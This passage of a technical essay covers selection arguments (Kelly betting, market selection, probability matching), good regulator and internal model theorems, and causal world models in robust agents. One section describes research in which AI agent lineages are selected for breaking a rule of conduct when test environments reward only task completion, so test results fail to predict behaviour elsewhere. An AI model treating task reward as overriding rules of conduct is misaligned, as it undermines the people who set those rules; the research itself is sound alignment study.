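This is highest where its slope is zero, so *q*/(1 + *f*) = *p*/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = *q* − *p*. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20 percent of their money. The table shows what happens to $100 over ten such bets.

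| Stake | Log growth per bet | Result of six wins and four losses | Average over all possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $116 | $122 |
| 20% | 0.020 | $122 | $148 |
| 50% | −0.034 | $71 | $259 |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | $619 |

Anyone who stakes more than about 39 percent of their money each time, such as half, loses money in the long run even though the bet is good. Staking everything gives the highest average, but that average comes entirely from a 0.6 percent chance of winning all ten bets and ending with $102,400. Anyone who keeps staking everything will eventually go broke.

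The gambler who stakes everything is maximizing expected money, which satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for coherent preferences. So selection by wealth can ruin a coherent agent. It also picks out one utility function from the many that the coherence theorems allow, because wealth grows fastest with the stake that maximizes its expected logarithm.

Kelly says that the logarithm appears only because it adds up over repeated bets, whatever the gambler thinks money is worth. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the rule is best only for investors with logarithmic utility. He was right about what investors should do, but his objection doesn't affect the claim about who ends up with more money. If two people bet on the same 1,000 games and 600 of the bets win, the one who stakes 20 percent of their money each time finishes with about 163 times as much as the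 one who stakes 10 percent. Kelly proved that the 20 percent bettor will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. This can take a long time, and after 100 bets the 10 percent bettor is still ahead about three times in ten.

The result shows only that the best bettor acts as if they knew the chance of winning. A bettor who stakes 20 percent of their money out of habit, with no idea of probabilities or logarithms, does exactly as well as one who calculates that stake. The habit still contains information about the games in a limited sense. If we know that the stake is the best one, we can infer the chance of winning from it, since a stake of 20 percent at even odds is best only when that chance is 60 percent.

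### When traders set the odds

Kelly's gambler faces odds set by someone else, but market prices depend on what the traders buy, so a rule that does well against some traders may do badly against others. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) review their earlier model, in which each trader follows a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among assets. If one trader saves at least as large a share as anyone else and divides it according to the true probabilities, that trader ends up with all the wealth. This is again what someone with logarithmic utility would do. Rational traders with other utility functions can lose everything to traders whose rules would not be rational for anyone.

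The result changes when traders plan their saving and investing together over the whole future. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied complete markets, where traders can buy and sell claims on every possible turn of events. They proved that if the economy's total resources stay within limits, survival depends only on traders' beliefs and patience, not on their attitude to risk.

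Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but one trader is sure that it is fair. This trader thinks it practically impossible that heads will stay near 60 percent forever, and so will happily sell any claim on consumption in that future to a trader who knows the true odds. Heads do stay near 60 percent, so the mistaken trader's consumption shrinks towards nothing. Being cautious changes only how quickly it shrinks.

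For repeated independent events like this, we can write each trader's prospects as an index:

log β − Σ P(*o*) log( P(*o*) / Q(*o*) )

Here β is the discount factor, the weight the trader gives to the next period relative to this one. P(*o*) is the true probability of outcome *o*, and Q(*o*) is the trader's estimate of it. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes. The sum is the penalty for wrong beliefs, which is 0.020 for the trader who thinks the coin is fair. This equals the Kelly growth rate in the earlier example, the rate at which someone who knows the coin's true probabilities can grow their money by betting against someone offering even odds. Patience can outweigh a penalty this small, so a trader with the wrong belief and a β of 0.98 will outlast one with the right belief and a β of 0.95.

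This result can also fail in incomplete markets, where over-optimistic traders may push asset prices so high that well-informed traders sensibly spend more now, save less, and eventually disappear. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that selection for correct beliefs can fail when consumption grows too quickly. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that when neither resources nor aversion to risk is bounded, survival depends on how a trader's forecasting errors compare with attitudes to risk. Attitudes to risk can matter even when total resources are limited, as in *Market selection in large economies* (2019), which considers a market of very many tiny traders where one trader's consumption can grow without limit although the total cannot.

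The theorems show which traits survive under particular trading rules, and changing the rules can reverse the result. They therefore don't establish that markets select for rational agents in general.

### Populations that share their luck

Populations compound in the same way as money. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) models creatures that choose once in their lives between actions *a* and *b*. In 60 percent of generations, *a* leads to three offspring and *b* to none. In the remaining 40 percent, *b* leads to three and *a* to none. Offspring inherit their parent's probability *f* of choosing *a*.

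Always choosing *a* gives an individual the most offspring on average, 1.8 against 1.2 for *b*. But the conditions are the same for everyone alive at the time, so a population that always chooses *a* dies out in the first bad generation. If a large population splits, its size is multiplied by 3*f* in a good generation and by 3(1 − *f*) in a bad one. Its long-run growth rate is

0.6 log(3*f*) + 0.4 log(3(1 − *f*))

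which is highest at *f* = 0.6. The winning type chooses *a* 60 percent of the time, a pattern called probability matching. Psychologists have long puzzled over it, because people and animals do it in experiments where always picking the likelier option would earn more. The population is following Kelly's rule. A gambler who puts 60 percent of a fortune on heads and 40 percent on tails at even odds has, in effect, staked 20 percent on heads.

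This result depends on the luck being shared. If each creature's conditions are independent of its neighbours', a large population that always chooses *a* grows by a steady factor of 1.8 per generation and outgrows the other types. Selection then favours the behaviour that is best for the individual. Brennan and Lo calculate that after 50 generations, such a population would be about 3,325 times as large as the best population exposed to shared luck.

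For exact matching to be optimal, the wrong choice must also leave no offspring. If it leaves one, the formula gives a best *f* of 0.7. If it leaves two, always choosing *a* is best, even when all individuals share the same luck. In general, randomizing helps only when each action sometimes does much better than the other.

This complicates the argument that selection produces expected-utility maximizers. An individual that chooses *b* four times in ten, even though *a* offers it more offspring on average, isn't maximizing its expected offspring. Only the lineage looks like a maximizer, and it maximizes the logarithm of its growth.

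### Lineages of AI agents

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) applied this model to AI. In the paper, a lineage is a set of copies of one agent, such as the deployed instances of a model. Each copy can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. For example, an assistant asked to share a document can send it or withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action produce *m* new copies, and the rest produce none. The rewards are independent across generations, and the lineage is so large that the share of copies taking each action is exact.

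If the environment rewards the task with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the copies does the task, the lineage's growth rate is log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*). As before, the best share is *f* = *p*. When the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations, the fastest-growing lineage has 80 percent of its copies do the task. A copy that follows this mixture succeeds 68 percent of the time, while one that always does the task succeeds 80 percent of the time. A lineage with any other share falls behind at a rate given by the same formula as the penalty for wrong beliefs in a market.

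A test environment that rewards only finished tasks therefore selects for agents that always do the task. If these agents move to a setting that sometimes rewards conduct instead, their lineage ends the first time that happens. Good results in the test environment are no evidence that the agents will behave well elsewhere.

Brennan and colleagues also show that selection can produce the same result as learning. Suppose there are many lineages, each with its own fixed share, spread evenly from 0 to 1. After *n* generations, *k* of which rewarded the task, the average share in the whole population is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With eight task rewards in ten generations, it is 75 percent. A single agent that counted the rewards and updated by Bayes' rule would choose exactly the same share. But no lineage has learned anything, because the record of past rewards is in the number of copies of each lineage,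 and inspecting any one agent would not reveal it.

Suppose an agent that does learn by counting has met a situation 100 times, and humans rewarded it each time for following the rule. It then enters a test environment that always rewards doing the task instead. The agent will probably break the rule at least once in its first twelve encounters there, although it takes 100 encounters before it is as likely to do the task as to follow the rule.

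Their experiments use small neural networks trained by gradient descent, so they test the effects of training rather than of selection among copies. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and others learned by REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. Over 20,000 rounds covering 144 situations, a prediction network that kept retraining on its whole history came very close to matching, with a growth shortfall of 0.0011 per generation. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking whichever action was rewarded more often. Their shortfall was at least 1.1, so a lineage behaving this way would shrink to a third of its size or less, relative to the best lineage, in each generation.

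The mathematics is sound, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not produce the behavior it predicts. The paper also shows that the prediction is sensitive to its assumptions. In the 80 percent example, the best share rises to 88 percent if luck is shared in only half of the generations, and to 89 percent if copies that break the rule keep a tenth of their offspring.

AI models also don't reproduce like this. All the deployed instances of a model usually run on the same weights, so shutting down the ones that behaved badly doesn't change the policy of the others, and the company can start new instances from the stored weights at any time. For selection to change behavior, the variants must differ in some way that their successors inherit.

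### What plays the part of wealth

When gradient descent trains a single network, nothing corresponds to wealth. A bad result shifts the weights a little but doesn't reduce the amount at stake in the next batch, so rewards add across batches instead of multiplying. Kelly described a gambler in this position, whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He does best by betting the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. Training on average reward likewise favours the action with the highest expected reward, as it did in the REINFORCE networks.

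Even a network trained to bet would not necessarily learn Kelly's rule, because the policy that training favours depends on the reward its engineers choose. If the reward is the money the network holds after ten bets, staking everything every time gives the highest expected reward. Staking 20 percent of its money each time is best if the reward is the logarithm of that final amount.

The usual loss in pretraining a language model is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The model is like a bettor dividing a fortune among all the possible next pieces, and the loss is lowest when that fortune would grow fastest. If a sentence continues one way in 80 percent of texts and another way in 20 percent, the best prediction gives the two continuations probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. This probability matching comes from the engineers'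 choice of loss, not from any compounding.

Competition for users among many deployed variants is a closer fit to the betting market. A model that attracts users brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power and for training its successors, so an early gain can compound. Most of the luck is probably independent across copies of a variant, since different users judge different answers, and this favors the variant that does best on average. But a ban or a serious accident affects every copy at once, and by the same mathematics, selection then works against variants that risk everything on one kind of behavior.

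But this kind of competition has had few generations, and Kelly's rule needs many to separate a good strategy from a slightly better one, so the competition is more likely to remove reckless variants than to perfect the rest. It can also choose only among the variants that companies release. The economist Armen Alchian made this point about firms in 1950, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote. He argued that a firm survives by doing better than its actual rivals, even if all of them fall far short of the best possible.

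## Regulators and the models they are said to contain

The coherence theorems and the Kelly rule are about what an agent chooses, but a result from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things) seems to show what an agent must contain. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They concluded that the brain, which regulates things to keep its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

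Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their paper's title suggests, and it doesn't require a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system. But people still build on the title. For example, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) treats good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between the two and applies the idea to AI.

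### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their setup, a system is in some state *s*, the regulator takes an action *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. At an airport, for instance, the state includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, and the actions come from the control tower. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*)

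Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower entropy.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a deterministic function of the system's state. To prove it, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. It could shift a little probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, just as going from 50/50 to 60/40 lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Therefore all the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can always take the same one and remain optimal. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators keep randomizing,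 but call them "unnecessarily complex". They call the function from states to actions a "model".

The trouble is that this function can be constant. Suppose a regulator looks after a cellar, and it rains on half of all days:

| Action | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on | Dry cellar | Dry cellar |
| Pump off | Damp cellar | Ankle-deep water |
| Water main open | Waist-deep water | Waist-deep water |

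Leaving the pump off gives two equally likely outcomes, so the entropy is 1 bit. Running it every day gives an entropy of 0. A pump that always runs is a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though it would work just as well with its switch taped down and nobody could learn anything about the weather by watching it.

In the last row, opening the water main every day also gives an entropy of 0, so by this measure flooding the cellar is as good as keeping it dry. Conant and Ashby start with a set of good outcomes, such as a hunter's shot hitting a pheasant, but the theorem uses only entropy. Their proof also assumes, for simplicity, that only one distribution of outcomes has the lowest entropy. If we delete the last row, the example satisfies this assumption and the best function is still constant.

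In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth writes that the theorem's original paper might have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a mathematics paper. He points out that the proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. A device that only receives the state and passes it on would therefore also count as a model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that the theorem is very useful for neural networks, because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

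### A memory that waits for its task

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator receives only an observation *x*, which may not determine the state *s*. The Bayesian posterior, P(*s* | *x*), gives the probability of each state given that observation. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator that doesn't vary its action needlessly acts the same way after both. Its action is therefore a function of the posterior.

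This is still an as-if conclusion, because the regulator may not calculate a posterior. Wentworth proved the result for regulators that maximize expected utility, but wasn't sure it held for entropy, where the best response to one observation depends on the responses to others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for entropy.

To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth changed the order of events. The regulator sees *x*, stores something about it in a memory M, and loses access to *x*. Only then does it receive a task *y*, and it has to choose an action from M and *y* alone. His Gooder Regulator theorem makes three assumptions about this regulator:

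- It acts optimally.
- Its memory holds as little information as optimal action allows.
- The tasks are varied enough that whenever two observations have different posteriors, some possible task has a different best action for each.

The theorem concludes that two observations leave the same memory exactly when they have the same posterior.

The proof has two halves. First, suppose two observations lead to different posteriors but leave the regulator with the same memory. Some task has a different best action for each observation, but the regulator will act the same way after both, so it can't be optimal. Now suppose two observations lead to the same posterior. In any given task, the same actions are best after either observation, so a regulator whose memory differs between the two stores more information than it needs.

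For example, suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or shut. The regulator gets two independent readings from a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time. Later, someone offers it a ticket that pays a dollar if the valve is open, at a price of either 30 or 70 cents. It should buy the ticket if the chance that the valve is open is higher than the price.

| Readings | Chance that the valve is open | Ticket at 30 cents | Ticket at 70 cents |
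|---|---|---|---|
| Both "open" | 94% | Buy | Buy |
| One of each | 50% | Buy | Decline |
| Both "shut" | 6% | Decline | Decline |

If the regulator knows from the start that the price will be 30 cents, it only has to store "buy" or "decline", which takes 0.92 bits of memory, measured by entropy. If either price might come up, it has to distinguish all three rows, which takes 1.58 bits. Storing both readings in order would take 1.90 bits, but the order is useless because "open" then "shut" means the same as "shut" then "open". The smallest sufficient memory therefore has exactly one setting for each posterior.

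The delay matters as much as the variety. If the price arrived with the readings, the regulator could look up the right decision in a table listing every combination of readings and price, and no part of the regulator would have to store anything equivalent to the posterior.

This improves on the 1970 theorem, but the conclusion is only about what information the memory holds. The memory could contain the labels A, B and C, or the instructions "always buy", "buy if cheap" and "never buy". Neither version contains a probability. If the sensor were right 90 percent of the time, the chances would be 99, 50 and 1 percent, but the memory and the decisions in the table would be the same. We could tell the two sensors apart by offering a ticket for 96 cents, which is worth buying only with the better sensor. Later theorems about agents with many goals recover models from behaviour in a similar way.

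The Gooder Regulator theorem does tell us where the information is, but only because Wentworth's setup already contains a separate memory.

### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby regarded feedback from errors as a primitive kind of regulation, because the regulator responds only after something has gone wrong. But control engineers have a theorem about such feedback with a stronger conclusion than theirs. In 1976, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham showed that if a controller reduces the error to zero, and still does so when the system's parameters change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. This result, the internal model principle, applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes.

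Suppose a draught removes heat from a room at a steady 2 kilowatts, and a heater supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree the room is below its target. The temperature settles 2 degrees below the target, because with a smaller error the heater couldn't replace the lost heat. Now suppose a controller instead sets the heater's power by a running total of the error. The power rises while the room is too cold and stops changing when the error reaches zero, by which time the heater is supplying exactly 2 kilowatts.

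Engineers call this running total an integrator. A constant disturbance *w* obeys the equation d*w*/d*t* = 0, and so does the integrator when the error is zero. In this sense, the integrator is a copy of the process behind the disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator instead.

Engineers still design controllers this way. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) describes a controller for disturbances that follow a polynomial in time. The controller contains one copy of the signal generator for each error it has to remove.

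In this linear form, the model is a component of the system that an engineer can identify, and removing it brings the error back. But it models only the source of the disturbances, not the room or the heater.

The result also depends on the error being exactly zero. Wonham (2018) notes in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that strong error feedback can shrink the error without an internal model. In the example, a heater with no integrator that supplied 20 kilowatts per degree of error would leave the room only a tenth of a degree too cold. A selection process that only requires the error to be within a tenth of a degree therefore doesn't guarantee an internal model.

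Wonham also proves a version that uses only sets of states and rules for moving between them, without linear equations. It assumes that the whole system always ends up in a set of states where regulation is perfect. While the system is in that set, the controller receives no error signal, so its next state depends only on its current one. The last assumption, called detectability, is that someone who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out the outside world's starting state.

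If two states of the world corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states in both cases forever, and an observer could never tell the two world states apart. This contradicts detectability, so each state of the world must have its own controller state. The controller's states also change in step with the world's, so they form a faithful copy of its dynamics.

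This result depends heavily on the detectability assumption. *The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language account of this version, suggests treating detectability as a rule for labelling states. If the controller never distinguishes two states of the world, we count them as one. The assumption then always holds, but the conclusion may be trivial. For example, a pump with its switch taped down never distinguishes rain from dry weather, so we would merge all weather into a single state, and the pump would contain a perfect model of that one state.

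### Models supplied by an observer

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a controller has an internal model in the abstract sense, an observer can also interpret the controller as updating beliefs about a hidden state. These beliefs are lists of possible states, without probabilities, and they change over time but never in response to what the controller observes.

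The same four researchers then dropped most of the assumptions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, start with an agent, an environment, and a set of good combinations of their states. The agent is a good regulator if some of these good combinations form a set R that the pair never leaves once it is inside. For each agent state *x*, we can then list the environment states that R allows alongside it:

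ψ(*x*) = { *y* : (*x*, *y*) is in R }

In the theorem, this list is the agent's belief. The theorem shows that the belief always updates consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environment state that is still possible.

Suppose a lift controller tracks the current floor with a counter. The good combinations are those where the counter matches the floor. When the counter is at 2, the list contains only floor 2. When the controller sends the lift up one floor, the counter changes to 3 and the belief changes to floor 3.

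The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its supposed belief that the door is somewhere in R never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with the beliefs of a detective, which change with every clue. They acknowledge that the model is partly the observer's creation, because the observer chooses what counts as the agent, what its goal is, and which set R to use. The proof is correct, but because of these choices it shows only that a system can be described as if it had a model. It doesn't establish whether a trained system is more like the detective or the doorstop.

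Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to measure how much of a model there is. He treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs, and writes K for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A good regulator makes the world's output simpler, so its success is the gap Δ between K of the output with the regulator off and K with it on. The model is the information that the two programs share:

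M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

This is a fact about the pair of programs, not a choice of interpretation, but it doesn't pick out any part of the regulator as the model. Ruffini gives every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length. He then proves that, given the output *x* with the regulator on, the probability of any particular pair is at most

*C* × 2^M(W:R) × 2^(−Δ)

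for some constant *C*. From this he concludes that when Δ is large, the regulator very probably shares a lot of information with the world.

The bound is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Ruffini mentions that a sharper bound has an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)). A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most about K(R), and the extra factor cancels any advantage from sharing more.

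Suppose we record whether the cellar is wet or dry over 1,000 days of weather as random as coin tosses. With the pump off, the record takes about 1,000 bits to describe. With the pump on, the record is "dry" 1,000 times, so Δ is close to 1,000. But a taped-down switch takes only a few bits to describe, so it can share only a few bits with the weather. It is also among the simplest explanations that fit both records. A large Δ therefore shows that the regulator makes a difference, but the regulator may do so by blocking outside influences rather than by modelling them.

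### Memory in a trained network

Of all these results, Wentworth's theorem looks the most useful for machine learning, because it doesn't require zero error or a preference for predictable outcomes. It applies naturally to networks in two ways. A recurrent network, which reads its input one piece at a time and carries forward a fixed number of values, has a memory much like M. We can also treat the weights of any network as the memory, because they keep some information from the training data, and the network later receives new questions without access to that data.

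The theorem applies less well to what a language model retains within a single conversation. Most large language models are transformers, which can access the stored results of processing every earlier word in their context. If a question comes at the end of a long document, the model can go back to the relevant passage, so it doesn't need to summarize the document in advance.

The premise about minimal memory is usually false, because the ordinary training loss measures only how well the network does its task. Storing useless information doesn't increase the loss unless it interferes with the task. However, only half of the proof depends on this premise. The other half, which shows that different posteriors require different memories, assumes only optimal action and varied tasks. So we should expect a network that performs almost perfectly on varied tasks to keep nearly all the distinctions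 that those tasks depend on, and possibly many others. Nayebi's results on average regret develop this half of the proof into lower bounds on memory.

Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which supplies part of what is missing. The usual penalty adds λ Σ θ² to the loss, so each training step also shrinks every weight by a small fraction. If a weight makes no difference to the task, nothing counteracts this shrinkage. At 0.01 percent per step, the weight loses about 63 percent of its size in 10,000 steps. A connection that only stores useless details will therefore shrink toward zero.

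But the penalty applies to the size of the weights, not to the amount of information in memory. A network can record a distinction as the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 just as well as between 1 and 2, as long as later layers can amplify it. Useless information can also survive as a by-product of weights that the task needs.

Limited capacity forces a network to discard information, but it produces Wentworth's result only if the memory is just large enough for optimal decisions. In the valve example, a regulator with three memory settings has to treat the two mixed readings alike to act optimally, while one with four can keep them apart. With only two settings, the regulator can't act optimally at both prices, so the theorem no longer applies, and training will favour whichever distinction earns more. Real networks usually have far more memory than such a simple task needs. A recurrent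 network that carries forward 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each has room for 16,000 bits, and this task needs 1.58. Engineers could supply the missing premise by adding a penalty for each bit of information that the memory carries, but ordinary training has no such penalty.

Even if every premise held, we would know very little about the network's internal organization. Wentworth's setup treats the part of the regulator that turns the memory and the task into an action as a single box. It could contain a planner that searches through possible futures, or a table with one row for each combination of memory and task. The theorem also allows the memory to encode the posterior in any way, however scrambled.

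Li and colleagues require more than this before saying that a network contains a world model. A simple function, such as a linear one, must be able to recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. To count as learned, this state must be harder to recover from the raw input than from this activity. They also recommend changing the internal state to see whether the output changes with it.

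The valve regulator could fail the test for a learned model even if its memory stored the posterior as a plain number. Each "open" reading raises the chance that the valve is open by the same 44 percentage points, so a linear function can compute the posterior directly from the sensor readings. If the memory stored the posterior in scrambled form, a linear readout might not detect it, although the theorem would still hold.

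## Agents that adapt to changed environments

Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem relies on varied tasks. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) keeps the task fixed and varies the environment. It proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its score, and that the model is exact if the regret is zero. Richens and Everitt call this a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It excludes trivial cases such as the pump that always runs by assuming that no single policy is best in every environment.

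### Causal models and interventions

A causal Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

P(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = Π P(*v*ᵢ | direct causes of *v*ᵢ)

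An intervention changes a variable from outside. If it forces the variable to take a certain value, we drop that variable's table from the product and leave the other tables alone. Correlations don't contain enough information to do this. If infections cause fever, hospital records will show the two occurring together, but the records could look the same if fever caused infections. A drug that forces everyone's temperature down would distinguish the two cases, because it cures the infection only if the arrow runs from fever to infection.

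Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which give a variable a new value that depends only on its old one. For example, an intervention might fix the variable, flip it, or add 2 to it. They also allow mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random with given probabilities. We can describe all of these without knowing which variables cause which, so the proof doesn't assume the causal structure it is meant to recover.

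### The switching point

Suppose a hidden variable *X* equals 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. An agent guesses its value and scores 1 if the guess is right. The best guess is 1, but from that guess we can infer only that *X* is at least as likely to be 1 as 0.

Now suppose that with probability *q* someone sets *X* to 0, and otherwise leaves it alone. We tell the agent what *q* is. *X* now equals 1 with probability 0.8(1 − *q*), so guessing 1 is best until

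0.8(1 − *q*) = 0.5

which happens at *q* = 0.375. If we raise *q* slowly and see the agent's guess switch at 0.375, we can work backwards. The original probability must be 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 0.8. We have recovered it from the agent's guesses without ever seeing *X*.

If the original probability were 0.6, the switch would come at about 0.167. An agent that is optimal for every *q* must therefore behave differently in the two cases. An agent that always guesses 1 does equally well in the original environment, but it scores nothing when *q* is 1.

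Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof uses gambles with known probabilities to find an agent's unknown utilities. Richens and Everitt reverse this method, using known utilities to find unknown probabilities.

### From one variable to a whole graph

Suppose that *X* has a hidden cause *Z*, which doesn't affect the score in any other way. *X* equals 1 with probability 0.9 when *Z* is 1, and with probability 0.6 when *Z* is 0. To find these probabilities, we force *Z* to each value and repeat the procedure. The agent switches at 0.444 when *Z* is 1 and at 0.167 when *Z* is 0. The difference shows that *Z* affects *X*. If *X* caused *Z* instead, forcing *Z* wouldn't affect *X*, so the agent would switch at 0.375 both times.

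We can then take another step back. Without any intervention on *Z*, we already know that *X* equals 1 with probability 0.8. If *z* is the chance that *Z* equals 1, then

0.9*z* + 0.6(1 − *z*) = 0.8

so *z* is 2/3. The agent's guesses about *X* have revealed how common *Z* is, even though nobody asked it about *Z*.

The full proof applies this method first to the variables that directly affect the score, then works backwards along the arrows. To check for an arrow, it holds the other possible causes fixed so that an indirect influence doesn't look like a direct one. If a variable has more than two values, an intervention merges all but one of those values, which leaves one unknown probability at a time. The proof also covers clues that affect the score only by informing the agent's decision, but it recovers nothing about variables that don't influence the score.

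The observer must supply the list of variables and the scoring rule, and can then infer the arrows and probabilities from the agent's behaviour. The agent may not divide up the world into the same variables. As with the Gooder Regulator theorem, the conclusion is about what information the agent has.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely the score varies but never its average. If we drew an environment's probabilities at random from a smooth distribution, we would have no chance of drawing an exception, but also no chance of drawing the rules of chess, in which every probability is exactly 0 or 1. So the theorem may not cover the orderly environments that people build.

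Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can calculate the best policy after any intervention, and for any other score that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model cause roughly proportional regret. More speculatively, Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence. The theorems support only part of this idea, because they show that an outsider could extract a model from the agent and use it to plan for a new goal, but the agent itself may be unable to do so.

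A firmer consequence is that no training method can guarantee low regret after every change if the training data don't determine the causal model. For example, a network trained to diagnose infections from ordinary hospital records can't learn from those records alone whether its diagnoses should change when everyone takes a drug for fever. That requires data from interventions or some further assumption.

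### Agents with some regret

Richens and Everitt scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measure regret as a difference in average score, not as a fraction of the best score. In the guessing game, guessing 1 beats guessing 0 by 0.6 − 1.6*q* on average. An agent whose regret is at most 0.05 can guess either way when the difference is smaller than that, so it may switch guesses at any *q* between 0.344 and 0.406. We would then estimate the original probability to be between 0.76 and 0.84.

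For the general formula, let *Q* be the average advantage of guessing 0 over guessing 1 in the original environment, which is −0.6. Let Δ be the same advantage when someone has certainly set *X* to 0, which is 1. If δ is the limit on regret, the error in our estimate of *Q* is at most

δ(1 − *Q*/Δ) + terms of order δ²

With δ = 0.05 this is 0.08, which means an error of 0.04 in the probability. The error bars that an observer can guarantee are up to twice as wide, because the observer doesn't know where the agent switched within its permitted range.

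For small δ, the error in every probability in the graph grows in proportion to δ. The procedure accepts an arrow only if the effect is too large for these errors to explain. The recovered graph therefore contains no false arrows, but it may leave out true arrows that are weak.

However, the constant of proportionality can be very large. To find *z*, we had to divide by 0.3, the difference *Z* makes to *X*. If our estimate of 0.8 is off by about 0.04, *z* could be anywhere from 54 to 81 percent, even if we know the other two numbers exactly. For each further link of the same strength, we divide by 0.3 again. A variable three links back from *X* can change the chance that *X* equals 1 by at most 0.027, which is smaller than the error of about 0.04.

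Mistakes near the switching point also barely lower the score. At *q* = 0.38, an agent that still guesses 1 loses only 0.008 on average. Selection for a high score therefore puts very little pressure on the choices that reveal the probability most precisely.

Richens and Everitt tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables and an arrow between them. Their simulated agent took the best decision, except that it chose at random whenever the worse decision fell within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30 percent of the original difference in score between the two decisions, the procedure still found the direction of the arrow about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This is encouraging for extracting causal models from agents, but the researchers calculated the agent's decisions from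 the true model, so the experiment doesn't test whether training produces agents like this.

### Which agents meet the premises

The theorem assumes that the agent receives a description of each change, which most real agents do not. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting without a description is strictly harder. An agent that can do this could also receive the description and ignore it, so the theorem still applies.

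This reply is correct, but an agent without announcements will often fail to meet the premise. The agent in the guessing game observes nothing, so if it isn't told *q*, the best it can do is guess 1 with probability 0.375, and its regret can then be as high as 0.375. Low regret after unannounced changes is possible only if the agent can detect the changes from its observations. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner for such situations, which tracks the probability of each change and each state of the world. It shows how to use a causal model, but because the planner starts with one, it isn't evidence that agents must learn one.

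The theorem also requires low regret after every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables that the agent never observes. With 20 binary variables, a direct use of the proof would test each variable under more than 500,000 settings of the others and look for about ten million switching points. A serious failure at any one of them breaks the regret limit. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to reveal a less complete model, but they don't work out how much less complete. Nayebi's result requires only low average regret for the same level of causal knowledge. Neither result extends to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case.

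The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence anything in the environment that affects the score. Weather forecasting satisfies this assumption, because forecasting rain doesn't make it rain. The assumption fails for a robot that moves boxes and for most reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt thought that it mainly simplified the proof.

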